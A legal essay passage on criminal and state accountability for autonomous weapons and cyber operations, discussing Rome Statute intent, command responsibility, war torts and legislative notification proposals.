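Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, intentionally directing attacks against civilians is a war crime. A prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused directed an attack in connection with an armed conflict;
- the object of the attack was civilian;
- the accused intended the attack and knew that its object was civilian.

This crime does not require a death, although the equivalent crime in Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury. The Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC has interpreted the quoted phrase as virtual certainty.

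Few soldiers confess to such knowledge, so judges infer it from what happened. In February 1994 a shell hit the Markale market in Sarajevo. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the shell had come from territory held by Bosnian Serb forces and that no military target was nearby. It concluded from these findings that the attack on civilians was intentional or reckless. Jain argues that the same method narrows the responsibility gap, because a court can infer what a soldier must have known without direct evidence of the soldier's thoughts.

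Inferring intent from the choice of target works less well for autonomous weapons. A gunner who shells a market has chosen where to aim, so the lack of a military target is good evidence of intent. If software chose the market, a programming error is a plausible innocent explanation. The prosecutor would then need other evidence, such as test results, earlier mistakes and the precautions the soldier took or ignored.

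### Three people and one strike

A hypothetical program monitors a border region and marks vehicles that it classifies as rocket launchers. In trials, 3 of every 100 vehicles it marked were ordinary lorries. An operator approves one of its recommendations to strike, and the missile kills a family moving house.

The operator directed the attack but believed that the lorry was a launcher. Approving the recommendation too quickly was careless, but carelessness does not count as knowledge. If the video had shown children climbing into the lorry, judges could conclude that the operator must have known, although the operator could still try to prove otherwise. An operator who deliberately switched off the video to avoid seeing who was there would be harder to judge. English law treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Jain reports disagreement about whether the Rome Statute does.

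The commander who authorised the program knew that any one strike had a 3 per cent chance of hitting an ordinary lorry, which is far from virtual certainty. Over 200 strikes, though, the commander should have expected about six such mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 99.8 per cent. The commander was therefore almost certain that the campaign would hit a civilian lorry, but not that this strike would.

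A prosecutor would emphasise the campaign as a whole, but the defence probably has the better argument in emphasising the individual strike. The crime concerns the object of a particular attack, and commanders in most long bombing campaigns know that some targets will turn out to be civilian. The prosecutor could instead charge the commander with launching a disproportionate attack, but would then have to prove the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

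The programmer is the least likely of the three to face a war crimes charge. A war crime must be connected to a particular conflict, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime and without such a connection. Marta Bo, a lawyer whom Gaeta cites, thinks they could be responsible if they foresaw the crime, because their code continues to shape what the weapon does. A programmer who loosened the matching rules during the war at the army's request would have the required connection, but the prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty state of mind. Gaeta also suggests, without developing the idea, making the duty to review new weapons a personal one, so that someone who seriously neglected it could be prosecuted.

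### Whether accepting a risk is enough

The commander's criminal liability depends on whether knowingly accepting a risk to civilians can count as intent. Lawyers call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*, and it is close to recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal considered it enough that a commander was reckless about whether the people attacked were civilians. The ICC's rules require intent and knowledge on that point too, and in 2012 its judges held that the Rome Statute excludes *dolus eventualis*, so a commander whom the tribunal would have convicted might be acquitted at the ICC.

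According to Gaeta, Bo thinks the ICC must either interpret intent to include the most serious forms of risk-taking or leave most indiscriminate attacks unpunished.

Jain considers the boundary less firm than it looks. It would be odd to convict a soldier who was certain of hitting civilians and acquit one who was 95 per cent sure. When judges infer intent from the circumstances, they in effect treat the worst recklessness as intent. Jain describes this practice without endorsing it and accepts that it covers only extreme cases, in which a reasonable commander could not have failed to know. A 3 per cent error rate falls well short of that. The ICC also focuses on grave, usually large-scale crimes, so it would be unlikely to try anyone over a single lorry.

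For the remaining cases, Jain thinks prosecuting individuals may be wrong as well as difficult. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that staff had misidentified the building and that the targeting process had failed to catch the error. It thought criminal charges against the pilots or senior leaders would be inappropriate. Unnamed officials have attributed the strike on the school at Minab to similar errors.

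This is a fair way to treat people involved in an institution's first mistake, but it is much less convincing when commanders keep using a system unchanged after learning that it kills civilians.

### Can software be a subordinate?

Under command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for failing to act, even if they neither wanted nor ordered a crime. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Effective control" here means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, which differs from the International Court of Justice's test of the same name for attributing private conduct to a state.

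Command responsibility easily covers cases in which soldiers use autonomous weapons to commit crimes. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) goes further and treats the software itself as the subordinate because, like a soldier, it works within a system through which the commander can give orders, monitor their execution and withdraw it from the field. On this view, software that carries out an order in an unexpected way has only processed the information differently, so it has not disobeyed.

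The commander's control is doubtful if the software attacks too quickly for anyone to intervene, or works inside a closed network like the one Stuxnet entered. The commander has no control if the software pursues a goal outside its orders. Programmers within the chain of command normally support the commander's control. A programmer outside the chain might share that control in exceptional cases, if they determined how the weapon behaved and the commander relied on this without question.

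Buchan and Tsagourias explain what the duties of prevention and punishment require of a commander when the weapon is software. The commander must have the weapon tested, understand its limits and restrict where and for how long it runs. After a violation, the commander must have the fault repaired or withdraw the weapon. If the software is already in a closed enemy network and nobody can recall it, the commander may even have to warn the enemy. Few commanders would want to do this, but it might be the only way to protect a hospital on the same network.

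The argument is weakest on what counts as a crime. Command responsibility requires subordinates to have committed crimes, and software is not a moral agent. Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether software could have the necessary knowledge, but prefer the view that the harmful act alone is enough. Attacking civilians, however, is a war crime only if someone does it intentionally. If a human analyst had honestly mistaken the family's lorry for a launcher, the commander would have no crime to answer for, but under their approach the same mistake by software could make the commander a criminal. That might encourage better testing, but it avoids the intent requirement without openly changing it.

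The Rome Statute also refers to crimes by "forces" under a commander's control, which most naturally means people. Comparing software to a soldier becomes less useful as the software becomes more independent, because the commander loses the control on which guilt depends. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that highly autonomous weapons pose serious challenges for the doctrine.

### "Had reason to know" and "should have known"

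Courts have disagreed about how much a commander must know to be held responsible for subordinates' crimes. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, a commander could be held responsible if he "had reason to know" of the crimes. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the trial judges interpreted this as "should have known". The Appeals Chamber rejected that interpretation in 2004, ruling that negligence was not a basis for guilt and that the commander must have had information available to him that gave notice of the crimes.

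Malik and colleagues infer that knowing what an autonomous system could do is not enough to establish command responsibility. They quote the judges' remark that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" does not suffice, but the judges were discussing people who order crimes. For command responsibility, general information can be enough if it puts the commander on notice. A report that a program had repeatedly mistaken hospital servers for military ones might provide that notice. The ruling is more helpful to a commander whose force never tested the program, because no such report would exist.

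The Rome Statute is stricter, since it covers a military commander who "should have known". In a preliminary ruling in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, ICC judges said that commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that negligence can be enough for liability. A commander would then have to keep the software up to date, question its reports and pay attention when security companies publish its defects. The trial judges in Bemba's case did not deal with the point, so this reading has less authority than the Blaškić ruling on the older wording.

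Even under the Statute, a commander is expected to know only what a reasonable commander would have known. It may be unreasonable to expect anyone to predict how a learning program will behave in an unfamiliar network. But Buchan and Tsagourias add that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon that nobody has tested or can reliably predict. Unpredictability may therefore excuse a commander for failing to foresee a particular attack, but not for deciding to use the weapon.

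### War torts

In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law caused by autonomous weapons, even if no individual is guilty. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Crootof based her proposal on a rule in many legal systems that anyone who carries out an unusually dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the damage it causes, regardless of fault.

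Article 91 of Additional Protocol I already requires a party to a conflict to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Jain agrees that state responsibility is often a more suitable remedy than prosecution. But a state can still argue that its forces made an honest and reasonable mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake excuses the state. Strict liability would remove that argument. Surviving relatives would not have to prove that the army had tested its program badly, which they could hardly do without the army's records.

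Claimants would still need somewhere to bring their claims. Foreign states are usually immune from such suits in national courts, so Crootof's proposal would depend on governments agreeing to a claims commission or some other forum. Rich states might also treat compensation as an affordable cost of war, particularly if the treasury paid rather than the armed force.

If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, a state would pay when software mistook the lorry for a launcher, but might not when an exhausted pilot made the same mistake. That could discourage an armed force from adopting software even where it made fewer errors. A rule that covered all mistaken attacks would avoid this problem, but states would be even less likely to accept it.

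### What legislators can find out

Compensation comes after harm, but legislators in a democracy may also want a say beforehand. Law professor Ashley Deeks, whose chapter is also in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, describes how legislatures control the use of force. Germany's parliament must normally approve foreign deployments in advance, except in emergencies. France's government must inform parliament of an intervention within three days and needs its approval to continue beyond four months. Legislatures also vote on military budgets and question officials.

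Many of these rules apply to troops, and an autonomous cyber operation may not send any abroad. It may also be over before legislators can meet. An operation inside computer networks has no battlefield for journalists to visit, so legislators depend even more on what the government tells them. Deeks notes that the US Congress spent months trying to see a classified policy on who approves offensive cyber operations.

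Deeks recommends setting limits in law before a crisis. A legislature could require human confirmation before an attack, reversible effects or fixed barriers to escalation. It could also appoint independent experts with security clearances to examine secret systems. A 2018 American law shows how advance permission can act as a limit. It authorises cyber operations against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran when one of them is conducting a sustained campaign of cyberattacks. The military would have difficulty relying on that permission to use software that cannot tell who is attacking.

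### Notice within 72 hours

The fourth level of Malik and colleagues' framework is review by a legislature. To put this into practice, they propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising autonomous offensive cyber systems that can start operations without human approval of each one and might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would confirm that it had identified who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, and the committee would publish a censored summary.

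They compared six oversight bodies and found that the laws that give committees access to secrets often keep them away from current operations.

| Oversight body | Legal right to secret information | Obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | It can examine an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing one |
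| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Their rules on advance notice cover covert action by intelligence agencies, not most military operations |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No | It depends on what the government volunteers |
| Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel | The government has a duty to inform it but may refuse | Its remit covers the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
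| France's Parliamentary Delegation for Intelligence | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the instructions that authorise them |
| Australia's Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

Malik and colleagues conclude that "at most one" of the six could lawfully receive the notice today, namely the American intelligence committees. They suggest building on a Canadian law that lets a minister block review of an ongoing operation. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

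Their account of American military operations is incomplete because it describes the reporting of offensive military cyber operations as a quarterly briefing that cannot show which operation a commander authorised. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* also requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after such an operation, subject to exceptions. The Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons* sets the same deadline after the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon. The provision on quarterly briefings expressly preserves the reporting of sensitive operations.

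Under these rules, Congress already receives reports on individual military cyber operations. The rules do not refute the "at most one" finding, because they require notice after an operation or use, while the proposal would start the reporting period at authorisation. The difference matters most for software that runs for months, since the duty to report within 48 hours "following" a sensitive operation might not begin until the software stops.

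Even the proposed deadline may be too late for fast software. In the invented case of the eleven databases, the program did its damage within two days, so a government could wipe the medicine supplier's records and still notify legislators on time. An earlier deadline, or notice before release, would give legislators a better chance of preventing harm, but governments would resist it more strongly. The proposal is more useful for creating a record that the government cannot easily rewrite after something goes wrong than for preventing harm.

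As Malik and colleagues acknowledge, the original trigger also makes the duty depend on a government's internal finding about who commanded the system, so the government can avoid the duty by never making that finding. They therefore recommend attaching the duty to the authorisation itself.

### Questioning the reviewers

A government could also meet its duty by submitting a form that reflects no real review. Malik and colleagues would let the committee privately question the technical staff who reviewed the system. They argue that false testimony is harder to sustain than a false document, because follow-up questions can expose contradictions. For example, a reviewer who never opened the authorisation record would struggle to explain what it contained.

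This would probably catch some lies and careless reviews, but it would not catch honest misunderstandings. Officials who believe the same wrong account can repeat it consistently however many questions they are asked. Deeks gives the example of the National Security Agency, which misdescribed its collection of telephone records to the court that supervised it. The director of national intelligence explained in 2013 that the error was unintentional. The system was complex, and different parts of the agency did not share an understanding of how it worked.

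Legislators may also lack the knowledge to ask the right questions, and some cannot compel anyone to answer. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, the Indian and German bodies have no power to compel evidence and the French one has only limited power. When Malik and colleagues had three instances of a language model repeat the coding, the results agreed least on these powers.

Motivation is another difficulty. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators prefer to wait for complaints, like firefighters waiting for an alarm, because regular inspection takes time and brings little reward. Malik and colleagues hope that each notice will serve as an alarm and prompt an inspection, but they know of no direct test of their mechanism. The incentive to inspect may be particularly weak in secret work, since a legislator who finds a serious fault may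 be unable to tell voters.

Testimony would be more useful if the committee had its own technical experts to check it against the system's logs and test results. The experts could also run the target description on sample data that includes civilian systems. In the hypothetical case, the engineers might have truthfully told the committee that their program matched only the database product used by the enemy army. An expert who asked for a list of the product's other customers would have found the medicine supplier.
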